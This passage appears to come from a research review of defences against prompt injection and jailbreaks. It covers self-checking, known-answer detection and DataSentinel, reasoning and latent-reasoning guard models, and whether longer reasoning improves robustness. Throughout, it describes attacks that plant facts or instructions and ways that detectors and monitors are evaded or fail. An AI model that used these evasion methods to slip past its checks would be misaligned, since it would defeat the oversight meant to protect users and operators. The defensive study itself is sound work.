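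How a model is asked to check its answer also matters. *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (Zhang, Zhang and Foerster, 2024) has the model repeat its answer instead of classifying it. Safety training gives a model much more practice at refusing than at labelling text, so a refusal to repeat the answer can flag it as harmful.

Checks on answers also have to distinguish accepting a false claim from correcting it. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) compared a keyword search with a language model as judge. If an attacker plants the claim that France's capital is Lyon, an answer that says "not Lyon, but Paris" still contains the keyword "Lyon". On such planted factual claims, the keyword search had a false-positive rate of 83%, measured against the judge's labels.

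### Comparing several answers

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) looks for disagreement among answers to the same prompt. Its purpose was to find hallucinations, false statements that a model invents without anybody's interference. When a model knows a fact, its answers should agree on it, whereas invented details tend to change from one answer to the next. The version that uses a language model as the checker works as follows:

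1. The model answers a prompt.
2. It answers the same prompt *N* more times, with some randomness in the choice of words.
3. For each sentence of the original answer and each new sample, a language model says whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1.
4. The average for a sentence is its inconsistency score:

S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

Suppose the original answer says a museum was founded in 1912. If two of five samples support that date and three give other years, the sentence scores 0.6.

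The survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists other ways to measure agreement, including comparing numerical representations of sentences, counting word sequences, and checking whether generated questions have the same answers in each text. Using a language model as the checker gave the best results but required the most computation. The test data was a fairly narrow set of 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people.

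Agreement among a model's repeated answers is good evidence that it isn't guessing. Suppose a model has no information about a museum's hours and picks one of five plausible opening times at random. The chance that five independent answers all agree is 5 × 0.2⁵, or 0.16%.

But suppose the model retrieves a planted page that says noon, and repeats this 98% of the time. Then all five answers say noon with a probability of 0.98⁵, or about 90%. A genuine page would produce the same agreement, so a low inconsistency score does not distinguish the two pages. It means that the answer is stable given the retrieved text, which the attacker wrote. The samples would be informative only if some of them came from different evidence, for example with the suspect page removed.

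One common defense, voting, generates three to five answers, classifies each as safe or harmful, and goes with the majority. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, point out that voting fails when the attack works so reliably that every answer is harmful.

### When the checker reads the attack

The main problem with self-checking is that text written to manipulate one language model may also manipulate another. An application that gets the scoring model to approve a candidate may also get the checker to report no problem, especially if the checker is a copy of the scoring model.

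Developers have tried three remedies for manipulation of the checking model. The first is to use a separate model, which helps if the two models fail on different inputs, though the separate model still reads the attacker's words. The second is to run the check in a new call without the earlier conversation, so that instructions planted there cannot influence the verdict. The checker still reads any suspect text it has to judge. The third is to ask the checker a narrower question, which limits the damage. If the software accepts only "yes" or "no", a manipulated checker can return a wrong verdict but cannot send an email.

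Wang's experiments show how much the context can matter. Wang planted four kinds of material in models' instructions and tools: false facts, preferences such as always recommending one programming language, instructions to override a policy, and personas. Wang then measured contamination, the share of runs in which Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite judged that the response reflected the planted material.

One experiment tested self-reflection, in which the model must check before responding that its answer doesn't adopt any injected preference or instruction. The model ran this check in the same context as the planted material.

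| Model | Trials per condition | Contamination without defense | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 75% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 | 70% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 | 100% | 55% |

On GPT-4o-mini, self-reflection made no difference. Filtering the output, setting a strict order of priority among instructions, and validating against trusted references each lowered contamination to 25%.

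Contaminated runs on Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 14 to 16. Wang suggests that the extra step gave the model another opportunity to reaffirm the planted instruction, but a difference of two runs could easily be chance, so the increase is weak evidence that the step does harm. The drop from 20 contaminated runs to 11 on Gemini 2.0 Flash is much harder to explain by chance.

The 100 trials on GPT-4o-mini may also amount to little more than four distinct cases. They consist of four scenarios run 25 times each, at a setting that removes randomness from the model's choice of words. Nearly all the contamination rates for the seven conditions are exact multiples of 25%, as would be expected if each scenario almost always gave the same result.

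In a separate experiment on eight models, Wang moved the check into a new call with a clean context. A third condition used external validation, which can compare an answer with reference outputs produced before the attack. Each percentage comes from about 20 runs. The baselines differ from those in the self-reflection experiment, so figures from the two tables are not directly comparable.

| Model | No defense | Check in a clean context | External validation |
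|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35% | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 70% | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 50% | 10% |

The clean-context check lowered contamination on every model, by a median of 36.5% of the baseline. The largest reduction was on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, but that result deserves less weight because the same model was the judge in these experiments. External validation did at least as well on every model, but it is closer to an upper bound than a practical option, because it requires a trusted reference for every answer and an operator who had those would have little need for the model.

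Clean-context checks worked best on planted false facts, which the checker can compare with what it learned in training. It can't check a planted preference this way, because its general knowledge doesn't include which programming language a particular operator wants it to recommend. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, the model rejected a planted claim about France's capital in all ten runs, even ten turns later, but followed planted preferences in all ten. Some other models kept repeating false facts too, so a model that knows the correct fact may still fail to correct a false one. A checker also probably has no reliable knowledge of some facts, such as a small museum's opening hours.

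### Studies that report gains

Several studies report that self-checking works well. They mostly test whether a model can recognize dangerous content, which safety training has taught it to do.

Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, check the answer while the model is still writing it. Every 32 tokens, their software pauses and adds a sentence that introduces a check on whether the text so far is harmless or harmful. It does not let the model write out a verdict. It compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words as the next word:

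flag if p("harmful") > p("harmless")

If the software flags the text, it returns to the last checkpoint that passed and generates a new continuation from there, or gives a safe fallback answer. The checking sentence never appears in the final answer.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded. CodeChameleon is a jailbreak method that disguises requests as code, and the language-game prompts disguise the wording of requests.

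| Model and test | No checks | One check | Checks until the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, HEx-PHI requests | 77.5% | 11.1% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, HEx-PHI requests | 44.4% | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, CodeChameleon | 96.4% | 92.3% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, CodeChameleon | 93.3% | 67.6% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, language games | 88.6% | 85.2% | 46.2% |
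| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, language games | 95.8% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

On HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests, a single check stopped most of the requests that would otherwise have succeeded. Disguised requests were much harder to stop. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only catch content that the underlying model identifies as harmful.

The checks barely changed scores on ordinary tasks. Llama, for example, solved 79.8% of a set of school mathematics problems without checks and 80.7% with them. But these problems don't resemble dangerous requests, so the scores give little evidence about false alarms on legitimate questions about medicine or computer security.

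More checks take more time, so Phan and colleagues trained a small network to predict how many checks a prompt needs from the model's internal representation of it. With this predictor, Llama took about 4,000 seconds on a set of harmless summarization tasks and let through 8% of attacks. With one check for every input, it took 4,822 seconds and let through 10%. The predictor needs access to the model's internals, which makes it less convenient than self-checking alone.

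*Defend LLMs Through Self-Consciousness* (Huang and Nonato de Paula, 2025) puts the whole check into a single prompt. In Basic Mode, the model answers a question, scores the answer's harmfulness from 0 to 10, and refuses if the score is above 0. In Enhanced Mode, the model writes five answers and refuses if any scores above 0. The table gives the share of attacks blocked on 720 malicious prompts, for four of the seven models tested.

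| Model | No protection | Basic Mode | Enhanced Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 39.4% | 77.4% | 97.1% |
| Mistral | 14.3% | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| Zephyr | 11.5% | 79.6% | 66.3% |
| Falcon | 11.7% | 36.9% | 48.6% |

Writing five answers worked worse than writing one for Zephyr, and slightly worse for Mistral. Huang and Nonato de Paula suggest that the more complex procedure may be the reason. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, and they have to write five answers, score them and apply the rule correctly in a single reply. Each answer also follows the previous ones in the same text, so the five are not independent samples.

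The study measures only the share of attacks blocked and the extra running time, not how often harmless requests are refused. A model that refused every request would block 100% of attacks, and the rule of refusing when any score is above 0 makes refusals more likely. If each of the five scores independently had a 2% chance of being above 0 for a harmless answer, Enhanced Mode would refuse 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, of harmless requests.

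Jaiswal and colleagues compared five defenses on six open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, testing each defense on each model with 74 elaborate jailbreak prompts. The most effective defense used DeepSeek-R1 as a judge, giving it the user's prompt, the finished answer and a list of safety rules. With this judge, attacks succeeded about 9.5% of the time on Llama 3.2 1B and never on two other models. The least effective defense filtered inputs by keywords and patterns, and attacks still succeeded about 42% of the time on Llama 3.2 3B.

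They call the method "self-defence", but for most of the models the judge was a different model, so the result is better evidence for using a separate checker than for self-reflection. The absolute figures are also hard to interpret. Every run on these prompts used some defense, so there is no undefended baseline. Empty responses counted as safe, and one of the models with a 0% success rate, Qwen3 4B, had completed none of the 73 prompts in an earlier jailbreak test. Jaiswal and colleagues warn that a judge can also be manipulated, and that a model judging its own output may rationalize it.

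These gains are compatible with Wang's results. The three studies with gains tested for visibly dangerous content, while Wang's planted preferences lead to answers that look normal. To detect a change in such an answer, a checker needs a way to determine what a good answer would have been.

### Known-answer detection

The methods so far rely on the checker's opinion. Known-answer detection relies on its behavior instead: it gives the checker a tiny task and sees whether the suspect text distracts it. Liu and colleagues, who developed DataSentinel, trace the idea to a 2022 post by Yohei Nakajima. The procedure has four steps:

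1. The software draws a random string, the secret key, which the attacker does not know.
2. It writes an instruction to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows.
3. It appends the suspect text and runs a language model, the detection model, on the result.
4. If the key is missing from the output, it flags the text.

In symbols, with *g* as the detection model, *s_d* as the instruction containing the key *k*, and *x* as the suspect text:

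flag x if k does not appear in g(s_d + x)

Suppose the key is TQZMRWB. In the first job application, the candidate writes that they have kept the accounts of a small bakery for six years. This sentence contains no instruction, so the detection model outputs TQZMRWB, and the software passes the application on. The second application contains the same sentence, followed by an instruction to reply only with the word "approve". If the detection model follows this instruction, it outputs "approve" instead of the key, and the software flags the application.

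The checker doesn't have to decide what counts as an attack, and the software only has to search the output for a string. This narrow task worked far better than asking about attacks directly. When Liu and colleagues asked the same model, Mistral 7B, to answer yes or no to whether the data contained injected instructions, it answered yes for 89% to 100% of clean texts, depending on the type of text.

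A missing key does not prove that the text contains an injection, because the detection model may fail at its task, for instance by summarizing a clean text instead of ignoring it. The model may also return the key when an injection is present. Models that resist injections well are more likely to do this, which makes them poor detectors.

Liu and colleagues tested this with two models that other researchers had trained to resist injections, using each as both the detector and the target. With attacks optimized against the detector, known-answer detection missed 99% of injections with one model and 95% with the other. Of the missed injections, 5% and 4% succeeded on the target model. A model may ignore an injected instruction when its task is to repeat a key but follow it when its task is to classify a post. Even the failed attacks lowered performance on the real task, from 0.65 to 0.45 for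 one model and from 0.70 to 0.50 for the other.

### Training a checker to be easy to hijack

DataSentinel keeps the rule of known-answer detection but trains the detection model to be more vulnerable to injections. This makes the model more likely to follow any instruction in the suspect text and therefore omit the key from its output. DataSentinel does not change the target model, and the detection model's output goes only to the software that searches for the key.

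Training uses the cross-entropy loss ℓ(k, output), which is low when the detection model is likely to output the key. Training should make this loss low for clean texts and high for injected ones.

Training only on simple injections could leave the model unprepared for attackers who know about the detector. Liu and colleagues therefore set up a game between a simulated attacker and the detection model, in the form of a minimax problem:

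min over g of { average of max over x_c of [ −ℓ(k, g(s_d + x_c)) − α × ℓ(y_e, f(s_t + x_c)) ] + β × average of ℓ(k, g(s_d + x_t)) }

Here *f* is the target model, *s_t* is its real instruction, *x_t* is a clean text, *x_c* is an injected text and *y_e* is the output the attacker wants. The inner maximization simulates an attacker searching for a text that makes the detection model return the key while the target model carries out the injected task. The outer minimization trains the detection model to omit the key on such texts but still return it on clean ones. The weight α sets the importance of controlling the target model in the simulated attacker's objective, and β sets the importance of avoiding false alarms in training.

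Solving this exactly is impractical, so the training alternates between the two sides:

1. It picks one task at random from a set of 500 to serve as the injected task, and treats the others as real tasks.
2. A search program optimizes one short piece of connecting text for all the injected examples, which is much cheaper than optimizing each example separately.
3. The detection model trains on the resulting injected texts and on clean ones.
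4. The process repeats, three times in all.

This took about three hours on one graphics processor, which cost about 90 US cents to rent. All 500 training tasks were summaries of news text, while the evaluation covered seven types of task, including spam detection and grammar correction.

Liu and colleagues combined each of the seven real tasks with each of seven injected ones and tested nine attack methods, for 35,700 injected texts in total. The table compares several detectors. It gives false-positive rates as ranges over the seven types of clean text, and missed attacks as ranges over the seven injected tasks. The missed attacks come from NeuralExec, an attack that optimizes its wording by computer.

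| Detector | Clean texts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B with a yes-or-no question | 89–100% | 8–100% |
| Mistral 7B trained as an ordinary classifier | 10–98% | 20–55% |
| Meta's first Prompt Guard | 60–100% | 0% |
| Known-answer detection, no special training | 1–10% | 0–21% |
| DataSentinel | 0–1% | 0–1% |

DataSentinel missed at most 7% of attacks across all nine types and every combination of tasks. It took 1.6 seconds to check an input, while the target model took 15.3 seconds to process a task. A version built on a much smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, took 0.7 seconds and missed about 1% of attacks.

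DataSentinel flagged one of 700 clean texts, a false-positive rate of 0.14%, but the sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely. At that rate, a million inputs containing 100 attacks would produce about 1,400 false alarms. An operator cannot lower the rate by moving a threshold, because the key is either in the output or missing. Changing the balance between false alarms and missed attacks would require retraining with different weights.

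The clean texts were also mostly short pieces without instructions, such as text messages and film reviews. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel may flag harmless instructions, and suggest giving it context such as the chat history. This tendency probably explains why it flagged 40% of harmless requests to a recipe assistant in the PVDetector comparison. A request for a recipe is an instruction, and the detection model's training encourages it to follow instructions.

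DataSentinel is weakest when the injected task is the same as the real one. Liu and colleagues optimized texts to evade it, using sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative) as the injected task. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of these texts when the real task was something else, but 87% when the real task was also sentiment analysis. Known-answer detection without special training missed 93% when both tasks were sentiment analysis.

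In the matching case, the attacker can change the answer from negative to positive by adding words that contain no instruction. The detection model then has no attacker's instruction to follow, so it returns the key and the input passes. The planted page with the wrong museum hours would pass for the same reason.

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more general problem with known-answer detection, a structural flaw that DataSentinel shares.

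## Whether step-by-step reasoning improves detection

In most self-checking methods, the model gives a verdict immediately, although many current models can write out their reasoning first. Reasoning first might help a detector judge suspect text more accurately, and reasoning for longer might help a target model resist manipulation even without a detector. The two claims need separate evidence because a detector has to work at a very low false-positive rate, while a target model only has to give the right answer.

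### Guard models that write out their reasoning

A guard model is a language model trained to label requests and responses as safe or harmful. Llama Guard predicts the label directly, whereas GuardReasoner (2025) writes out its reasoning first.

In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) describe GuardReasoner's training data and use it to train their own guard model. The data consists of about 127,000 examples from four public safety collections. Each example contains a request, a response, the correct labels and a rationale written by a more capable model. The rationale works through whether the request is harmful, whether the response refuses it, and whether the response is harmful. Rationales average between three and four steps.

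A model learns to reason this way by minimizing

L = −log p(r, y | I, x, s)

averaged over the examples. Here *I* is the instruction to the guard model, *x* the request, *s* the response, *r* the rationale and *y* the labels. The loss covers every token of the rationale as well as the labels. GuardReasoner's largest version writes about 285 tokens per input, and 269 of them are reasoning, so most of the training signal comes from imitating rationales.

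*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models on nine safety benchmarks. On requests, GuardReasoner had an F1 of 81.0%, against 68.8% for Llama Guard 3, but it took 792 milliseconds per input instead of 29. The gain may not come from the reasoning, since the two models had different training data. Qwen3Guard, a newer guard model that writes no rationale, scored 83.7% or 76.5% on requests, depending on which of two ways its labels were read. A fairer test would compare the same model with its reasoning on and off.

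### Apple's comparison at low false-positive rates

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) ran this test at Apple on two tasks. The first was to decide whether a request or response was unsafe, using nine test sets. The second was to decide whether an answer was supported by its source document, using six test sets.

Chegini and colleagues tested three groups of models. Five were ordinary language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which they prompted either to reason first or to answer directly. Three others, including Alibaba's open model QwQ-32B, reason by default, so they switched off the reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section. The last three were trained specifically for one of the tasks: a Llama 3 model trained on GuardReasoner's data and two versions of Lynx, a detector of unsupported answers.

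To get a score, the researchers supplied the beginning of the final answer and measured the probabilities of the two possible labels as the next word. They calculated accuracy with a threshold of 0.5. For recall at a 1% false-positive rate, they raised the threshold until the detector flagged at most 1% of the harmless examples. The table gives percentages with reasoning on and off.

| Model and task | Accuracy, on | Accuracy, off | Recall at 1% FPR, on | Recall at 1% FPR, off | Recall at 5% FPR, on | Recall at 5% FPR, off |
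|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with safety training, unsafe content | 80.6 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 40.0 | 46.0 | 62.6 |
| QwQ-32B, unsafe content | 80.6 | 80.4 | 8.1 | 31.7 | 40.2 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version), unsafe content | 80.2 | 81.9 | 22.3 | 39.9 | 54.9 | 63.4 |
| Lynx 8B, unsupported answers | 83.0 | 71.9 | 35.4 | 46.5 | 60.5 | 59.0 |
| Lynx 70B, unsupported answers | 86.5 | 76.4 | 52.7 | 56.0 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
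| QwQ-32B, unsupported answers | 85.8 | 81.4 | 39.2 | 51.8 | 69.1 | 65.6 |

Reasoning usually raised accuracy, although it slightly lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and the untrained Llama 3 8B on unsafe content. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, every model in the table did better without reasoning. The safety-trained Llama, for example, caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

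Some of the accuracy gain on unsafe content probably reflects where the scores fall relative to the 0.5 threshold. The safety-trained Llama's AUROC fell from 0.884 to 0.855 with reasoning, so it ranked texts slightly worse overall even though its accuracy rose. On one test set, its AUROC without reasoning was 0.950 but its accuracy was only 66.6%, which a better threshold would have raised considerably. The gain on unsupported answers looks more genuine, because reasoning also raised Lynx 8B's AUROC, from 0.843 to 0.876. Comparing an answer with a document takes several steps, which a model can work through in writing.

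### Why errors look certain

Reasoning pushes scores toward 0 or 1. When the safety-trained Llama reasoned, most of its scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even for texts it misjudged. Without reasoning, it gave more scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes tended to have lower confidence.

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful texts, and the operator can accept at most 10 false alarms. When the detector reasons step by step, it misjudges 30 harmless texts, but it gives all of them a score of 0.99, the same as 750 of the harmful ones. The operator has to set the threshold above 0.99 and misses all 750. Without reasoning, the detector misjudges 80 harmless texts, but a threshold of 0.8 flags only 10 of them and catches 400 harmful texts.

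Chegini and colleagues also tracked confidence by cutting the reasoning off after each token and reading the label probabilities. In one example, the probability assigned to "unsafe" for a harmless prompt rose from 9% to 99%. The average over all false positives rose similarly. Part of this rise is a selection effect, since a harmless text counts as a false positive only if its final probability is above 50%, but that does not explain why the probabilities end up so close to 100%.

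A likely reason is that the label has to agree with the argument before it. Once a model has written that a prompt asks for something illegal, "unsafe" is almost the only label that fits. Any remaining uncertainty is about which argument the model would write on another attempt, which a single run does not show.

The pattern reverses when a model makes very few errors when it reasons. On CovidQA, a set of medical questions, QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flagged only 2.4% of supported answers at the default threshold. Its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without.

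Safety training on rationales made reasoning more harmful to detection at strict thresholds. It lowered Llama 3 8B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 15.7 points when the model reasoned, but raised it by 8.2 points when the model did not. Developers who train a guard model on rationales may therefore get higher recall at strict thresholds by having the deployed model answer without reasoning first.

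### Stated confidence and combined scores

API customers may not see label probabilities, so they might ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues tested this with QwQ-32B on unsafe content. At a 1% false-positive rate, stated confidence gave a recall of 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, and detected nothing on several test sets. Label probabilities from the same prompts gave a recall of 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it.

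The two kinds of score ranked texts similarly, with an average correlation above 0.8. Stated confidence seems to be weak because a model uses only a few distinct numbers. If it answers "95" for 3% of harmless texts, a threshold can flag all of those texts or none, so no threshold gives a false positive rate of 1%.

One of two remedies Chegini and colleagues tried was to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least a certain percentage sure, such as 90%. On ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% false-positive rate. Overall, answering without reasoning still gave higher recall at that rate.

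The other remedy, running the model both with and without step-by-step reasoning and averaging the two scores equally, worked better. On CovidQA, the combined score had a recall of 79.2% at a 1% false-positive rate, higher than either mode alone. On unsafe content, for the five ordinary language models, the combined score's accuracy was within about one percentage point of the better mode's, and its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was within about three points. Averaging can help because a harmless text gets a very high combined score only if both modes give it a high score. The operator still has to run the full reasoning, plus one short extra run.

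The study tested detection of unsafe content and unsupported answers, not manipulation itself. Some of its safety test sets contain jailbreaks, but it reports no separate results for them, and it includes no prompt injections. An answer that repeats a planted document would count as supported. The effect on confidence could well carry over to injection detectors, but that needs to be tested separately.

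### Reasoning without written text

Written reasoning is slow because a model generates it one token at a time. Several guard models from 2026 use latent reasoning instead, in which the intermediate steps are lists of numbers inside the model and never become words.

Sai and colleagues train their guard model, CoLaGuard, in stages:

1. The model learns to write a rationale and then the labels, as GuardReasoner does.
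2. The developers delete the first step of each rationale and put a latent step in its place. At a latent step, the model receives its own previous activation as input instead of a word.
3. They replace one more written step at each stage, up to six.
4. In a last stage, they delete any text that remains in longer rationales.

The loss covers only the remaining words and the labels. The latent steps have no text to imitate, so they learn whatever helps the model predict what follows. A raw activation is an unfamiliar input for a model used to word embeddings, so CoLaGuard mixes two ingredients:

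input = α × h + (1 − α) × e

Here *h* is the previous activation, and *e* is the average embedding of the words the model considers likely to come next, weighted by their probability. During training, α falls from 1 to 0.6. Averaged over five collections of requests, CoLaGuard had an F1 of 84.2%, compared with 84.4% for GuardReasoner, and ran 12.9 times as fast.

REALGUARD, Liu and colleagues' guard model, starts from GuardReasoner. After each latent reasoning step, it computes the probability that the reasoning is finished, and it outputs its labels once that probability exceeds a threshold. The largest version takes only 1.6 latent steps on average. The table gives their measurements for models with 8 billion parameters.

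| Guard model | Reasoning | F1 on requests | F1 on responses | Milliseconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | none | 68.8% | 65.1% | 29 |
| Qwen3Guard, more favorable reading on requests | none | 83.7% | 79.1% | 64 |
| GuardReasoner | written | 81.0% | 81.0% | 792 |
| CoLaGuard | latent | 79.4% | 81.7% | 59 |
| REALGUARD | latent | 82.8% | 81.6% | 57 |

Latent reasoning removes nearly all of the delay with little or no loss of accuracy. On 3,095 adversarial examples, including many jailbreaks, the 3-billion-parameter versions of REALGUARD and GuardReasoner had F1 scores of 94.1% and 94.0%. But Qwen3Guard, which does no reasoning, is nearly as fast as REALGUARD and does better on requests. Much of the benefit credited to reasoning may come from the training data.

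A human reviewer cannot read latent steps, so REALGUARD has a separate small model that writes an explanation on request, which adds about a quarter of a second. A language model acting as judge rated up to 88% of these explanations acceptable. The small model writes them after the verdict, so even a convincing explanation might not describe what led to it.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-GUARD, a model that runs the latent steps in a single pass instead of one after another. It learns from a slower "teacher" that writes the best case for a harmless reading of a prompt, then the best case for a harmful one, and then compares them. LR-GUARD replaces these three texts with 32 learned tokens, and training moves its activations for each part closer to the teacher's.

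When training and test data came from the same source, LR-GUARD's F1 scores on three benchmarks were 88.0%, 88.9% and 83.7%, compared with the teacher's 87.2%, 89.1% and 82.3%. LR-GUARD processed one input in 505 milliseconds instead of 9,821, and in 70 milliseconds when only the verdict was needed. It caught 96.7% of the jailbreaks in a separate collection.

Islam and colleagues also tested whether the learned tokens affect the verdict. When they replaced the activations at those positions with those from a prompt with the opposite label, the model's confidence in the correct label generally fell.

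*LPG* (2026) applies latent reasoning to policies that the operator supplies, and its guard model ran about five times as fast as the strongest reasoning model in its comparison. Islam and colleagues point out that speedups from different papers are not comparable, because the hardware, the number of inputs processed at once and the slower baseline differ. The main accuracy comparisons in this work use F1, so they do not show whether latent reasoning pushes scores toward 0 and 1 as written reasoning does.

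### Longer reasoning in the target model

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks better when they use more computation for reasoning. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what to expect.

Many of their tests used arithmetic, where it is easy to see whether an attack has worked. The model had to solve a problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Some attacks filled the passage with examples of the wrong behavior. In others, a second language model revised the attack up to 25 times in response to its failures. More attacker effort raised the success rate, but for a fixed amount of effort, the rate usually fell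 toward zero as the target model reasoned for longer.

Prompt injections gave a similar result. The model answered questions using a web page where the attacker had inserted instructions to output a particular word. In most settings, longer reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero. A version of o1 that accepts images also classified altered photographs more accurately when it reasoned for longer, although its accuracy on unaltered photographs improved too.

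Zaremba and colleagues report several exceptions:

- When the attacking model could rephrase harmful requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It usually removed the signs of bad intent and asked for general information on the subject. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a grader stricter than the model's own policy, since many of the answers may not have broken the policy at all.
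- Some attacks became more successful at first as reasoning increased, then less so. With very little reasoning, the model could not work out the pattern that the attacker wanted it to follow.
- An attacker who could insert arbitrary numbers in place of word embeddings succeeded almost every time, given enough of them. Ordinary users have no such access.
- Some prompts led o1-mini to reason less than usual, which made it easier to attack. Operators could detect this, because an unusually short run of reasoning is visible to whoever runs the model.

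Forty human attackers also tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules, without knowing how much it was reasoning. They collected 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of reasoning, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
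| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest reasoning level took these attackers about twice as many attempts as the lowest, so reasoning slowed them down but did not stop them. The top three levels differed by only one or two of the 80 transferred prompts.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute the mixed results to differences in how clear the rules are. Reasoning helps a model apply a rule such as "ignore the marked passage" to an unfamiliar case, but it helps less when the rule leaves unclear whether an answer is acceptable.

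### Budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens

OpenAI ran its experiments on proprietary models and gave few details of how it varied the reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers set a length for the reasoning in each run. If the model reached that length, software ended the reasoning and asked for the final answer. If the model tried to stop earlier, the software added the word "Wait" so that it would continue.

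Each prompt injection test gave the model a main instruction and some data with an unrelated instruction inside it. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the unrelated instructions with a budget of 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with 16,000. The share of attempts to extract a secret from its instructions that it resisted also rose, from about 60% to 80%. Larger budgets did not similarly improve refusal of harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

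Wu and colleagues attribute the gain on injections mainly to their prompts, which told the models not to follow instructions in the data. Longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to notice and apply this rule. The gain might be smaller in an application without such a rule. The lowest budget, 100 tokens, is also artificial because it cuts a model off soon after it starts. Part of the gain may therefore come from no longer interrupting the model so early.

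### When the reasoning itself counts

All these figures depend only on the final answer. Wu and colleagues then ignored the answer and counted a failure whenever the reasoning contained malicious material. By this measure, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. For R1-Qwen-14B, resistance to injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. Its resistance to secret extraction fell by roughly 60%, and resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across the models.

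The direction of this result almost follows from the definition. If each token has at least a probability *p* of being malicious, whatever came before it, the chance that at least one of *L* tokens is malicious is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L. The same formula applies to repeated attempts against a detector. With *p* at 0.0001, the chance is at least about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

Whether such a failure matters depends on the attacker's goal. For example, a model that finds a hidden instruction to approve a job candidate might reason that the instruction did not come from the employer and that it should score the candidate as usual. The injected instruction then appears in the reasoning but does not help the attacker.

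As the reasoning in Wu and colleagues' tests grew longer and contained more malicious material, final answers generally followed the injected instructions less often. If mentioning an instruction amounted to obeying it, the answers should have followed those instructions more often. For injections, then, much of the apparent reversal must come from cases where models mentioned the attacker's material and still gave the right answer. Wu and colleagues consider such cases less of a practical concern, because an attacker who plants an injection usually wants to change the final output.

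The agent benchmark in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of compromise, under which an injected instruction has to influence what the agent does or decides. Noticing, quoting or reasoning about the instruction does not count. Recognizing an injection does not prove that an agent is safe either, since Qwen3-8B often recognized one but failed to defend against it. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can therefore treat a mention as a sign that an injection is present, but it has to check the agent's actions to see whether the attack worked.

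In other cases, the reasoning can do harm even if the final answer is a refusal, because an attacker who can read it gets any secret password or dangerous instructions it contains. Hiding the reasoning helps, but Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which people extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least 10 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

Reasoning can also cause harm if the model can call tools while it reasons, because a malicious call takes effect regardless of the final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they could call outside software during their reasoning. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of injections that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87%.

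### Evidence from 2026

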